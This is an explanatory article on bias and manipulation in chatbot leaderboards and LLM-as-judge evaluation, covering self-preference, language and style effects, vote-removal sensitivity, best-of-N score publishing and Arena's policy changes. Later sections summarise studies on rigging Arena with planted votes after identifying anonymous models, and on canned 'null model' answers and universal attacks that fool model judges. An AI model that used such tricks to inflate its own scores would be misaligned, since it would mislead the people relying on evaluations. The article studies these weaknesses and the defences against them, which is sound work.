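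Even if GPT-4 had given itself a much higher win rate than people did, that wouldn't have proved it was biased toward its own answers. Its answers could have contained fewer factual errors than its rivals' answers, and it could have noticed errors that people missed, in which case the higher win rate would have been correct. Researchers could test for this bias by rewriting one model's answer in another model's style, but Zheng and colleagues saw no easy way to do that without changing the answer's quality.

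Ansari and colleagues instead kept the answer the same and changed the judge. They used 620 questions that practising US doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical AI service. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question. The same eight models then acted as judges. Each saw all eight answers at once, in random order and without names, and ranked them from best to worst. For each answer, Ansari and colleagues calculated

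self-preference = average place from the other seven judges − place from the model that wrote it

If the other seven judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the self-preference is 2. Writing good answers doesn't raise a model's self-preference, because both ranks are for the same answer.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). The average places in this table follow from the published win rates:

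| Model | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place from the other seven | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

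The measure understates the bias of a model whose answers already rank near the top. The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so it could have moved them up by only about one place. Its score of 0.97 is close to that maximum.

Any one of these judges might have ranked its own answers correctly, but all eight can't have. The places in a ranking of eight average 4.5, whatever the true order. The judges gave their own answers an average place of 3.4, so as a group they ranked them about 1.1 places too high. The ranking alone can't show which judges overrated their own answers most. Ansari and colleagues are having doctors review the answers, but the review was unfinished when they published.

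Several controls made little difference:

- Adjusting for the order in which the answers appeared left the average at 1.22 places.
- Without the list of grading criteria, on 100 of the questions, the average was 1.26. Only Qwen3.8 27B's preference was then small enough to be chance.
- Showing which model had written each answer, on 200 questions, reduced the average slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15.
- Self-preference appeared in all 30 medical specialties, from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine.

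In a separate test with 200 simulated consultations, the average was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

The judges also scored each answer out of five, but those scores alone would have been misleading. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges scored them, yet it ranked them above 94% of the competing answers. This can happen when a judge is strict with every answer but stricter with those from other models.

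Hiding the names makes little difference, so the judges are probably responding to the answers themselves. A model that ranks a certain drug as the best treatment will recommend it when answering and give higher scores to answers that recommend it. It may also favour the same structure and kinds of evidence in both roles. A model can do all this without recognising its own work. Human voters on Arena show a loosely similar bias when they favour models from the company whose model wrote the earlier part of their chat.

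A developer can reduce the problem by using judges from several companies, as Ansari and colleagues recommend, or by leaving out each judge's verdicts on its own answers. Leaving out those verdicts may not be enough, because judges also seemed to favour answers from their own company. The average effect for a company's two models was 1.27 places, but this includes each judge's preference for its own answers, so we can't tell from the study how much of the effect extends to the company's other model.

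### English and other languages

One proposed explanation for self-preference is that model judges rate familiar text higher. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model predicts each next word well. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for it, and so does most English text, because models train on so much of it.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested whether model judges favour English. They used multiple-choice questions that professional translators had put into 14 other languages, so the content was the same in each. Seven judges each chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one of them in English and the other in another language. The measure of bias was

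preference for English = accuracy when the correct answer is in English − accuracy when the correct answer is in the other language

If a judge is right 85% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second, its preference for English is 15 percentage points. A judge that just isn't very good at the questions would do about equally badly in both cases.

When the question was in English, the judges favoured the English answer in most cases. This is partly understandable, since someone who asks in English usually wants an answer in English, but the judges' task was only to pick the correct answer. When the question was in another language, the judges differed. Aya Expanse 32B still almost always favoured the English answer, while M-Prometheus 14B almost always favoured the answer in the language of the question.

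Familiarity explained only part of this. M-Prometheus tended to prefer answers it found more predictable, with a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 between preference and unpredictability. But the language still made a difference when answers were equally predictable.

On most chat tests, both answers are in the language of the question, so a preference for English would rarely matter. But Zhou and colleagues also found that when both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where some were close to guessing. A ranking of chat models in Yoruba from such a judge would be mostly random. The gap between languages was larger in subjects like psychology and business than in maths and engineering.

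### When a liking for style is a real preference

Style is often part of what makes an answer good, so a preference for it shouldn't always be discounted as bias. A recipe is easier to follow as a numbered list, and a beginner may need a longer explanation. Arena itself argues that rewarding style isn't wrong, because a chatbot has to communicate well, but it is concerned about style that hides errors.

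Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgeProfile* that judges who disagree about which answer is better often agree about how the answers differ. They had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 qualities, such as clarity and level of detail. Even when two judges picked different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the qualities. This figure excludes two judges with severe position bias.

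In one case, 19 judges compared two home-workout plans. All 19 rated plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight rated plan A more insightful. But they split 8 to 11 on which plan was better. They seem to have disagreed about what matters most in a workout plan, and neither side was clearly wrong.

People showed the same pattern in a small test with seven raters and 23 pairs. They agreed on the better answer 62% of the time and on individual qualities 92% of the time. But some disagreements are not a matter of taste. When model judges picked different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64% of the time, and when they disagreed about it, one of them was presumably mistaken.

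Style control can show how much a model's rank depends on the features in the equation, but not whether voters were wrong to like those features. Grok-2-mini's fall from 6th to 18th with style control is good evidence that its rank depended heavily on long, formatted answers.

Style control can also take away credit that a model deserves. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question where one model explains each step. The explanation makes the answer longer and may also make it more accurate, but the regression accounts only for the length. If good answers tend to be long, style control will underrate the models that write them. It also uses the same coefficient for every prompt, although headers that help in a technical guide would be out of place in a condolence letter.

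LMSYS wanted to run randomised trials to measure the causal effect of style on votes. Removing the bold text and headers from a random half of the answers would show how much formatting alone affects votes. Length is harder to test this way, because shortening an answer usually removes content as well.

Even a perfect experiment could not determine how much style should count. Someone choosing a chatbot for everyday use may want the uncorrected ranking, since they will read the same long, formatted answers that voters liked. A developer who plans to set the length and format would learn more from the style-controlled ranking.

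Developers can make this choice explicit for model judges. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's verdicts on the 87 qualities but reweighted them using examples of the preferences they wanted to match. Average agreement with those preferences rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. The right weights varied by dataset. For example, longer answers tended to win in one and lose in another.

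## Testing how easily a ranking can be shifted

Suppose model A beats model B in 50,500 of 100,000 votes. The 95% confidence interval for A's win rate runs from 50.2% to 50.8%, so A's lead is unlikely to be luck. But B would lead if someone removed 1,001 of A's wins, about 1% of all the votes. Ten million votes with the same win rate would make the interval ten times narrower, but removing about 1% of them would still reverse the order.

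A narrow interval also doesn't rule out that a developer published only the best of several results, that someone planted votes, or that the voters aren't the people whose preferences matter.

### Removing a handful of votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, measured how few votes someone would have to remove to change a ranking. Trying every combination is impractical, since 57,477 votes already make 1.65 billion pairs. Their test takes a shortcut:

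1. Fit Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes.
2. Choose a model inside the top group (the top one or top five, say) and a model outside it, starting with the two whose scores are closest.
3. Estimate how much the gap between those two scores would change if each vote were missing.
4. Pick the votes whose removal would help the lower model most.
5. Remove them, fit the scores again and check whether the order has changed.

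Upsets matter most in step 3. For votes involving the same model, the effect of one vote is roughly proportional to

actual result − expected result

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. If a model had a 90% chance of winning and lost, the difference is −0.9. If it lost to an equal, the difference is −0.5, so removing the upset helps almost twice as much.

In the last step, the software recalculates the scores without the removed votes, which confirms every reversal the test reports. The test can still miss fragile rankings, because some votes have a large effect together even when no single vote does.

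In an older public set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In those two votes, the lower-ranked version had lost to Vicuna-13B on a question about Python packages and to another small model on a request for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare the answers, it rated GPT-4's clearly better both times. The two voters may have made mistakes, but removing other losses to equally weak opponents would have had the same effect, because the Bradley–Terry model doesn't use the content of the answers.

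Huang and colleagues ran the test on several other sets of votes, and on basketball results for comparison:

| Data | Judge | Removed to change first place | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | None | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | Model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
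| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | Model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Neither human nor model judges gave rankings that were consistently harder to shift. On Chatbot Arena, changing the top-ranked model required removing fewer human votes than model verdicts, but changing the top three required removing fewer model verdicts (24, against 29 human votes). On MT-Bench, the ranking based on model verdicts was easier to shift.

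Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's ranking is harder to shift because its voters are skilled and its questions are carefully written. The simpler explanation is that MT-Bench compared only six models, some of them much weaker than others, while the Arena data covered more than 40. In the basketball data, nobody disputes who won each game, yet removing 17 games changed the top team. This supports the simpler explanation because it shows that close competition can make a ranking easy to shift even when every verdict is correct.

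### How much a near-tie matters

Removing one upset loss from a model with 4,000 votes raises its score by only about 0.2 points on Arena's scale. The two GPT-4 versions were therefore probably less than a point apart, which means people preferred the leader in at most about 50.1% of comparisons. With 4,000 votes, the margin of error on a score is about 11 points, so the two versions were already statistically tied before any votes were removed.

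The ranking became harder to change when Huang and colleagues took out the leader's close rivals. Without the second-placed model, changing the leader required removing 38 votes, and without the second to fifth it required removing 63. Those 63 votes are still only 0.1% of the data, but the percentage is misleading because most votes on a leaderboard don't involve the leader. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text leaderboard by seven points with 4,262 votes. By the same arithmetic, removing about 86 of its wins would erase that lead. Those wins are 2% of Carbon's own votes, which is a better measure of how secure the lead is than their 0.001% share of the leaderboard's 9.2 million votes.

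Ranks that allow for margins of error are only slightly harder to change. When Huang and colleagues let models with overlapping intervals share first place, removing 29 of the Arena votes changed which models shared it. Because intervals either overlap or don't, a tiny change can alter the result when two intervals barely overlap or narrowly fail to.

Removing votes at random has much less effect. Huang and colleagues ran 100 trials, deleting a random 1% of the data in each. The leader never changed in eight of their nine data sets, and on Chatbot Arena's human votes it stayed first in 77 of the 100 trials. The two-vote result describes a worst case, in which all the missing votes favoured the same side. That could happen if someone rigged the vote, or if a new filter removed the prompts one model was best at. The two-vote result is no reason to doubt large gaps further down the table.

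### Publishing the best of several scores

A developer can also gain from luck without touching a single vote. Suppose a model's true score is 1,200, and each test gives either 1,190 or 1,210 with equal probability. One test gives 1,200 on average. If the developer tests two identical copies and publishes the higher score, it gets 1,190 only when both come out low, which happens a quarter of the time. The average published score is

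0.25 × 1,190 + 0.75 × 1,210 = 1,205

The model is no better, but its score has gone up by five points. With five copies, the average would be above 1,209.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that large companies were benefiting from this on Arena. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and others are at universities and non-profit labs. Between January and March 2025, they collected 5,864 battles in which they asked the anonymous models who had made them. Arena discards votes from such conversations, so the battles didn't affect the ranking.

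The replies revealed 27 unreleased models from Meta and ten from Google on the main leaderboard, shortly before Meta launched Llama 4. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* says that one provider tested 27 private variants before making one public, which ranked second.

Even an accurate score is also of little use to people who can't get the model that was tested, as happened with Llama 4. Arena's April 2025 statement, quoted by Willison (2025), said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena added the downloadable version of Llama 4 separately and released more than 2,000 of the battles for inspection.

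### How large is the gain?

Singh and colleagues simulated a developer that tests ten variants and publishes the best, and reported a gain of about 100 points. LMArena disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, pointing out that the simulation draws scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers chose, and that this width determines the size of the gain.

LMArena is right about that. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a 100-point gain from ten variants requires the scores of a company's variants to have a standard deviation of about 65 points. An appendix to the revised paper gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, which implies a standard deviation of about 27.

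With identical variants, only luck is left, and the gain is much smaller. After 3,000 votes, chance gives a score a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. Singh and colleagues' formula for the gain from the best of N identical variants is

6.3 × √(2 ln N)

For 50 variants, this formula gives nearly 18 points, which is a little high. The exact average for a bell curve is 14, and LMArena's own simulation gave 11.

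Real variants do differ, and an unsigned note making Arena's case, *Feedback on Figure 7*, says the simulation confuses choosing a better model with choosing a luckier score. The two can be separated. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and chance adds 6.3. The best of 50 would then score about 47 points above the average variant. The share of that gain due to luck is

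6.3² / (6.3² + 20²) ≈ 9%

so about four points are luck and the other 43 are a real difference in how much Arena's visitors like the model. The published score would be only slightly too high. The comparison could still be unfair, because a company that tests 50 variants gets to find the one that suits Arena's visitors best, while a smaller rival may have tested only one.

Singh and colleagues also tried this on Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that they had left out the margins of error, about 20 to 27 points, and that the intervals overlapped, which it took as evidence that the system was working normally. But a developer can exploit this normal variation by publishing only the higher score. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release,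 scored 1,097 and 1,059.

Singh and colleagues also called private testing an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies, and they found no academic lab using it. LMArena replied that it had published its rules in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena had capacity for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. Even a published rule can help large companies most, because they have more variants to test.

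### Who gets the votes and prompts

Some models appeared in far more battles than others. In Singh and colleagues' sample, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in about 34% of battles on their busiest days, while the highest daily figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Each figure comes from a single day with 100 to 152 battles, but the gap is too wide to be sampling error. Arena deliberately showed new models more often, and OpenAI's peak came the day after the date in GPT-4.5's version name. LMArena said it also showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors better answers.

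Arena's reweighting is meant to keep uneven sampling from biasing the scores. Access to data is another concern, because a company that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt sent to it. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one model variant to 19.4% with three. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%.

LMArena objected to the paper's claim that open-source models had received only 8.8%, and put the share for open models at 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the lower one leaves out models like Llama, which anyone can download but whose licences carry restrictions. The revised paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for those with restricted licences, for a total of 38.6%.

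To see whether the data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, changing only how much of the training data came from Arena. They then compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard:

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the "112%" gain in the paper's summary. LMArena replied that the experiment is not direct evidence about Arena, because Arena-Hard uses 500 fixed prompts and a model judge, here GPT-4o, instead of human votes. That is correct, so the result does not show a 112% gain on Arena. But Arena-Hard's prompts come from Arena, and the flat MMLU scores suggest that the models learned to answer this kind of prompt without gaining general knowledge. Some of the benefit might have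 come from any set of real conversations, since the other training data focused on instructions, maths, code and multiple languages.

Recent prompts could be especially useful because some of them recur. Of the December 2024 prompts that Arena sent to Cohere's models, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, limit each company to about three private variants at a time, draw models for battles more evenly, and retire open and proprietary models at the same rate. They also asked for a full list of retired models. By their count, 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

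LMArena promised a public list of retired models in its May 2025 policy. It also said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. New votes dilute a lucky start gradually. If the first 3,000 votes overstate a score by 14 points and stay in the calculation, 2,000 new votes reduce the error only to about 8 points, and 27,000 would reduce it to 1.4.

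In September 2025, Arena introduced the broader "preliminary" label, which doesn't depend on how many variants a company tested. Arena's April 2026 policy also addresses the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a score before a model's public launch must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the model if the released version differs.

Arena has not adopted the two main proposals, publishing every score and limiting the number of variants. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants, learn the results privately and withdraw a variant before its score has settled. Developers can't stop the test of a model that is already public. The policy guarantees that at least 20% of battles are between public models only, so up to 80% could include an unreleased model.

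Arena seems to have become less open with its data. In its May 2025 policy, it promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July of that year, but in the 2026 versions it promises only "a fraction of the data". Outsiders need the full set of votes to run Huang and colleagues' test on the current ranking.

### Planted votes

Arena hides the models' names, but a person can often work out which model wrote an answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) identified the model with more than 95% accuracy. In an offline copy of Arena, about a thousand votes for or against a chosen model were then enough to change the ranking.

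In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) raised a model's ranking with only hundreds of planted votes in a test with 1.7 million historical ones. The method that needed fewer votes also used battles that did not include the promoted model. This works because the Bradley–Terry model fits all the scores together, so a rival's loss to any model lowers the rival's score.

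These numbers are about what one would expect, because adding a fake loss has roughly the same effect as removing a win. How easily a ranking can be shifted depends mainly on how close the models are and how many votes those models have, so the size of the whole site offers little protection.

Both studies used offline copies of the leaderboard, so they don't show that anyone has rigged the real one or that an attack would get past its defences. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* was a collaboration with Arena's developers, who already blocked bots, limited how fast people could vote and looked for malicious users, and were adding user logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for automated traffic. The study concluded that such measures make an attack much more expensive. Min and colleagues also tested several defences, but were less satisfied and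 called for stronger ones.

By May 2025, Arena was running reCAPTCHA on every chat and vote and capping daily votes from each network address. It also delayed each leaderboard update so staff could deal with problems first.

Since 17 September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous. It aims to catch both people who cheat and people who vote arbitrarily. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhao, Rush and Goyal in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five ranks.

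Suppose a filter removes voters whose choices are very unlikely. If 80% of visitors prefer model A to model B, the chance that someone with ordinary tastes would choose B ten times in a row is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. A run like that is good evidence that the person isn't judging the answers as others do. The threshold has to be strict, though, because removing everyone whose votes had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance would remove about a thousand of every million honest voters, including some with unusual but sincere tastes. A careful attacker could also vote normally most of the time, which makes detection harder but requires many more votes.

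### Answers that exploit a model judge

Outsiders can't plant votes when a developer runs a model judge privately, but the text of a competing model's answer can still manipulate the judge. Huang and colleagues cite two studies of this. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2025) reports high win rates for "null models", which return the same text whatever the question. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) investigates "universal" attacks, which work on many different answers.

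A person would see immediately that a canned reply doesn't answer the question, so anyone running a model judge can catch the crudest tricks by reading a sample of the winning answers. Subtler exploitation, such as the extra detail that raised GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate, is harder to spot because those answers do address the question.

Selective reporting is also easier with a model judge. A developer can run Arena-Hard on dozens of variants and publish only the best result. On Arena, at least the company running the leaderboard knows how many variants a developer has tested.

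### Who votes, and on what

Arena's voters choose themselves, and their mix can decide which model wins. Suppose programmers prefer model A 60% of the time, while everyone else prefers model B 55% of the time. If programmers cast 60% of the votes, A wins 54% overall:

0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 45% = 54%

If programmers cast only 10% of the votes, A wins 46.5% and B leads.

Singh and colleagues say that Arena's users lean towards developers, who may pose too many puzzles and maths problems. They point to a set of 33,000 Arena conversations that includes dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. At the time, Arena also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which ruled out most work on long documents. In its May 2025 policy, LMArena said it believed an open site would attract users who reflect the wider population of language-model users, but it offered no evidence for this.

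A pollster would deal with the problem by recruiting voters to match a chosen population, or by giving more weight to groups with too few votes. Both methods require knowing who the voters are, but the vote records that Chen and colleagues studied don't include that information. Scale AI recruits people from many countries for its competing ranking, which broadens the range of voters but doesn't by itself make them representative.

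Arena can more easily divide the prompts. In November 2025 it added rankings for eight occupational fields, such as law and government or medicine and healthcare, and one for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of all prompts. A lawyer can now look at the legal ranking instead of the overall one. But these categories describe the question, and the person who asked a legal question and judged the answers may not know any law.

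The mix of prompts on Arena also changes over time. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Such changes can distort comparisons with retired models, as Singh and colleagues showed in a simulation with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. When D was retired before the second task became common, B ranked too high because its ranking reflected its early wins over D but not the losses that would have followed. The simulated differences between tasks were extreme, so the result doesn't show how large the distortion is on Arena.

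A fixed question set avoids this drift because every model answers the same prompts, but someone still has to choose the prompts. MT-Bench weights maths and roleplay equally because its designers chose to, not because people use chatbots equally often for each. Arena-Hard's prompts reflect the tastes of Arena's self-selected visitors, and filtering narrows that range further.

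## Ranking models with a judge and correcting the result with human votes

A developer who needs a ranking before thousands of people have voted can use a language model judge to produce one, then check it against a few hundred human votes. The judge's rate of agreement with people is a poor guide to how much checking the ranking needs, because a judge that is wrong a third of the time can still put the models in the right order, and a more accurate judge can reverse that order.

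### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose people prefer model A to model B in 45% of comparisons, so B is better liked. One judge gets 34% of comparisons wrong, whichever model people preferred. A's share of its verdicts is

0.45 × 0.66 + 0.55 × 0.34 = 48.4%

so B still comes first. Another judge is wrong in only 10% of the cases where people preferred A, but in 30% of those where they preferred B. It agrees with people 79% of the time (0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.70), yet A's share of its verdicts is

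0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.30 = 57%

and the wrong model comes first.

Random errors shrink a lead without reversing it. With 34% of verdicts wrong, B's lead over an even split falls from 5 points to 1.6, and detecting it takes about 3,750 verdicts, compared with 380 human votes. That many verdicts from the judge that Lushtaku and colleagues used would cost about a dollar. More verdicts from the lopsided judge, however, wouldn't help.

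Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, define a judge's bias as its win rate for a model minus the model's true win rate. For A, that is 57% − 45%, or 12 points. They prove that a judge with agreement rate r can have a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction. With 85% agreement, the bias can reach 15 points, so the judge could rank two models in the wrong order unless their true win rates differ by more than 30 points. This worst case requires every error about one model to help it and every error about the other to hurt it. Real judges' errors are unlikely to line up this way, but a high agreement rate doesn't rule it out.

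A judge's errors can favor the worse model when both models are better than the judge. Suppose a judge's own answers to 100 yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key, and 80 of them are right. Model X gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model Y gets the same 80 plus 10 more. The key marks these extra correct answers as wrong, so X scores 95 and Y scores 90. Dorner and colleagues proved that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions if both models get right every question that the judge gets right. Chat judges don't mark answers against a key, but they have a similar problem when an answer is right about something the judge gets wrong.

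### Two-thirds agreement in a data-analysis arena

Sun and colleagues compared human and model-made rankings in DSArena in November 2026. They had three language models judge the pairs of reports from 500 of the site's comparisons. In 37 of the comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better charts and the other was more correct.

| | Agreement with users | Rank correlation with users' ranking | Chose the more correct report in the 37 cases |
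|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.2% | 0.64 | 67.6% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 66.6% | 0.54 | 78.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.2% | 0.46 | 78.4% |
| Users | – | – | 40.5% |

One comparison involved survival analysis, which estimates the time until an event happens. The user chose the report with the better charts. All three judges chose the other report, and two of them praised it for properly handling subjects whose event hadn't happened yet and for not treating a statistically insignificant difference as proof that two groups were the same.

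The 37 cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Nobody else checked which report was more correct, so the judges' choices mostly reflected their own assessments. With only 37 cases, the users' figure has a margin of error of about 16 points. The reports were also written by agents and average 13 pages, and a person skimming one for the main findings may rely on charts far more than someone reading a chat answer.

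The other differences between users and judges help show whether the judges' errors were random. A judge that got a random third of comparisons wrong would show each of the users' preferences at a third of its strength. If users picked the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, 19.7 points above an even split, this judge would pick it about 56.6% of the time. The last two columns compare such a judge with the average of the three real ones:

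| Report chosen | Users | Judge with random errors | The three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.6% | 56.7% |
| More pages | 68.9% | 56.3% | 57.6% |
| More generated files | 64.9% | 55.0% | 71.7% |
| More tool calls | 60.6% | 53.5% | 67.9% |
| Shorter running time | 37.4% | 45.8% | 31.1% |

Sun and colleagues highlight figures and pages as having the largest gaps between users and judges, but random errors alone would produce gaps of about that size. Random errors can't explain the last three rows, where the judges had stronger preferences than the users. The judges seem to have systematically favoured analyses with more visible work behind them.

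The low rank correlations are partly due to chance. With 500 comparisons, each of the 12 models appeared in about 83 on average, which gives a margin of error of around 75 points on Arena's scale. Six models in the middle of DSArena's full table are within 82 points of one another. Putting those six in random order would still give an average correlation of about 0.88, so their order alone doesn't explain figures as low as 0.46.

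### Why automatic chat tests appear to do better

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* that rankings from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard have had rank correlations of about 0.95 with Arena's. Each model in those tests answers at least 500 prompts, so chance affects their rankings less than it does with DSArena's sample. The models also differ widely in ability, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

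If 20 models formed ten close pairs, a judge that ranked the pairs correctly but reversed the two models in each pair would still have a rank correlation of 0.985 with the true ranking. That judge would be useless to someone choosing between two closely matched models.

Gao and colleagues tested this with 18 chat models. They left out pairs that Arena couldn't separate, then narrowed the rest to pairs with closer and closer Arena ratings. Nearly every judge's performance fell sharply. When GPT-4o judged answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, the measure of agreement fell by 0.25 once the models were within about 40 points of each other, so roughly one more pair in eight was in the wrong order. In November 2026, the top ten models on Arena's text leaderboard were within 26 points of each other.

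The choice of judge also mattered a great deal. These are rank correlations with Arena when each judge simply picked the better of two answers:

| Judge | AlpacaEval prompts | Arena-Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

Gao and colleagues say that Arena-Hard's prompts always gave a higher correlation than AlpacaEval's, but their results include exceptions. For example, when Llama 3.1 70B graded answers one at a time and the higher grade counted as a win, the correlation was 0.88 using AlpacaEval's prompts and 0.72 using Arena-Hard's.

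They also found that a plain choice between two answers usually worked better than Arena-Hard's five verdicts. For a fixed number of judgments, using more prompts was better than making more comparisons on each prompt.

Accuracy on single comparisons was an unreliable guide for choosing a judge to rank chat models. Gao and colleagues ordered 12 judges by how often they matched individual human choices, then by how well they ranked the chat models in the same data. The two orders differed substantially.

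### Five judges on Arena's own battles

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested newer judges on 4,000 Arena battles between nine models. Each battle was a real chat in which a person had voted for one of two answers. One of the predictions they published beforehand was that the judges' rankings would stay close to the human one, with a median Kendall's τ above 0.8. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite order. The actual median was 0.67, and the values ranged from 0.17 to 0.89.

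Nine models make 36 pairs. The last column of this table covers the 23 pairs where voters had a clear favourite. It counts those on which a judge didn't reliably reach the voters' result, even with the largest samples tested:

| Judge | κ with voters | Pairs in the wrong order (of 36) | Clear favourites missed (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 | 1 |
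| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 | 16 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 4 | 3 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 often disagreed with individual voters but still ranked the models well. One of their verdicts was often more informative than one human vote. On 22 of the 23 pairs, 25 of their verdicts were enough to identify the voters' favourite reliably, while eight of the pairs needed 50 or more human votes.

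More verdicts from GPT-6 Luna would probably not have fixed its results, because it favoured Anthropic's models much more than voters did. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closer to the voters than Claude Opus 5.5 did, despite being cheaper. Han and Kim point out that this shows Haiku's preferences are more like those of Arena's visitors, but doesn't mean its verdicts are more correct.

With only nine models, Han and Kim couldn't tell from the rankings alone whether a judge's errors were random, because each judge's τ was within the range that random errors could produce. The evidence of bias comes from comparing how judges and voters treated each company's models.

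### Correcting a judge with human votes

Instead of trying to find a judge without bias, a developer can measure the bias on a small sample and subtract it. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. For the win rate of one model, the formula is

corrected win rate = judge's win rate on many comparisons + (human win rate − judge's win rate on a labelled sample)

The labelled sample is a set of comparisons that both people and the judge have decided. Suppose the judge prefers A in 57% of 10,000 comparisons that nobody has voted on. In another 500, the judge prefers A 58% of the time and people prefer A 46% of the time. The corrected win rate is

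57% + (46% − 58%) = 45%

The same calculation can be read as a small adjustment to the human result. The judge chose A slightly more often in the labelled sample than elsewhere (58% against 57%), which suggests that the sample happened to suit A. The human figure therefore drops by one point, from 46% to 45%.

Seen this way, 10,000 cheap verdicts clearly can't replace 10,000 votes. The correction is only as precise as the measurement of the bias, which rests on 500 comparisons. With the error rates from the earlier example, people and the judge disagree 21% of the time. The difference between a vote and a verdict then has a variance of 0.21 − 0.12², or 0.196, while a human vote alone has a variance of 0.45 × 0.55, or 0.248. The variance of the corrected win rate is

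0.196 / 500 + 0.245 / 10,000 = 0.000416

About 600 human votes would give the same precision (0.248 / 0.000416).

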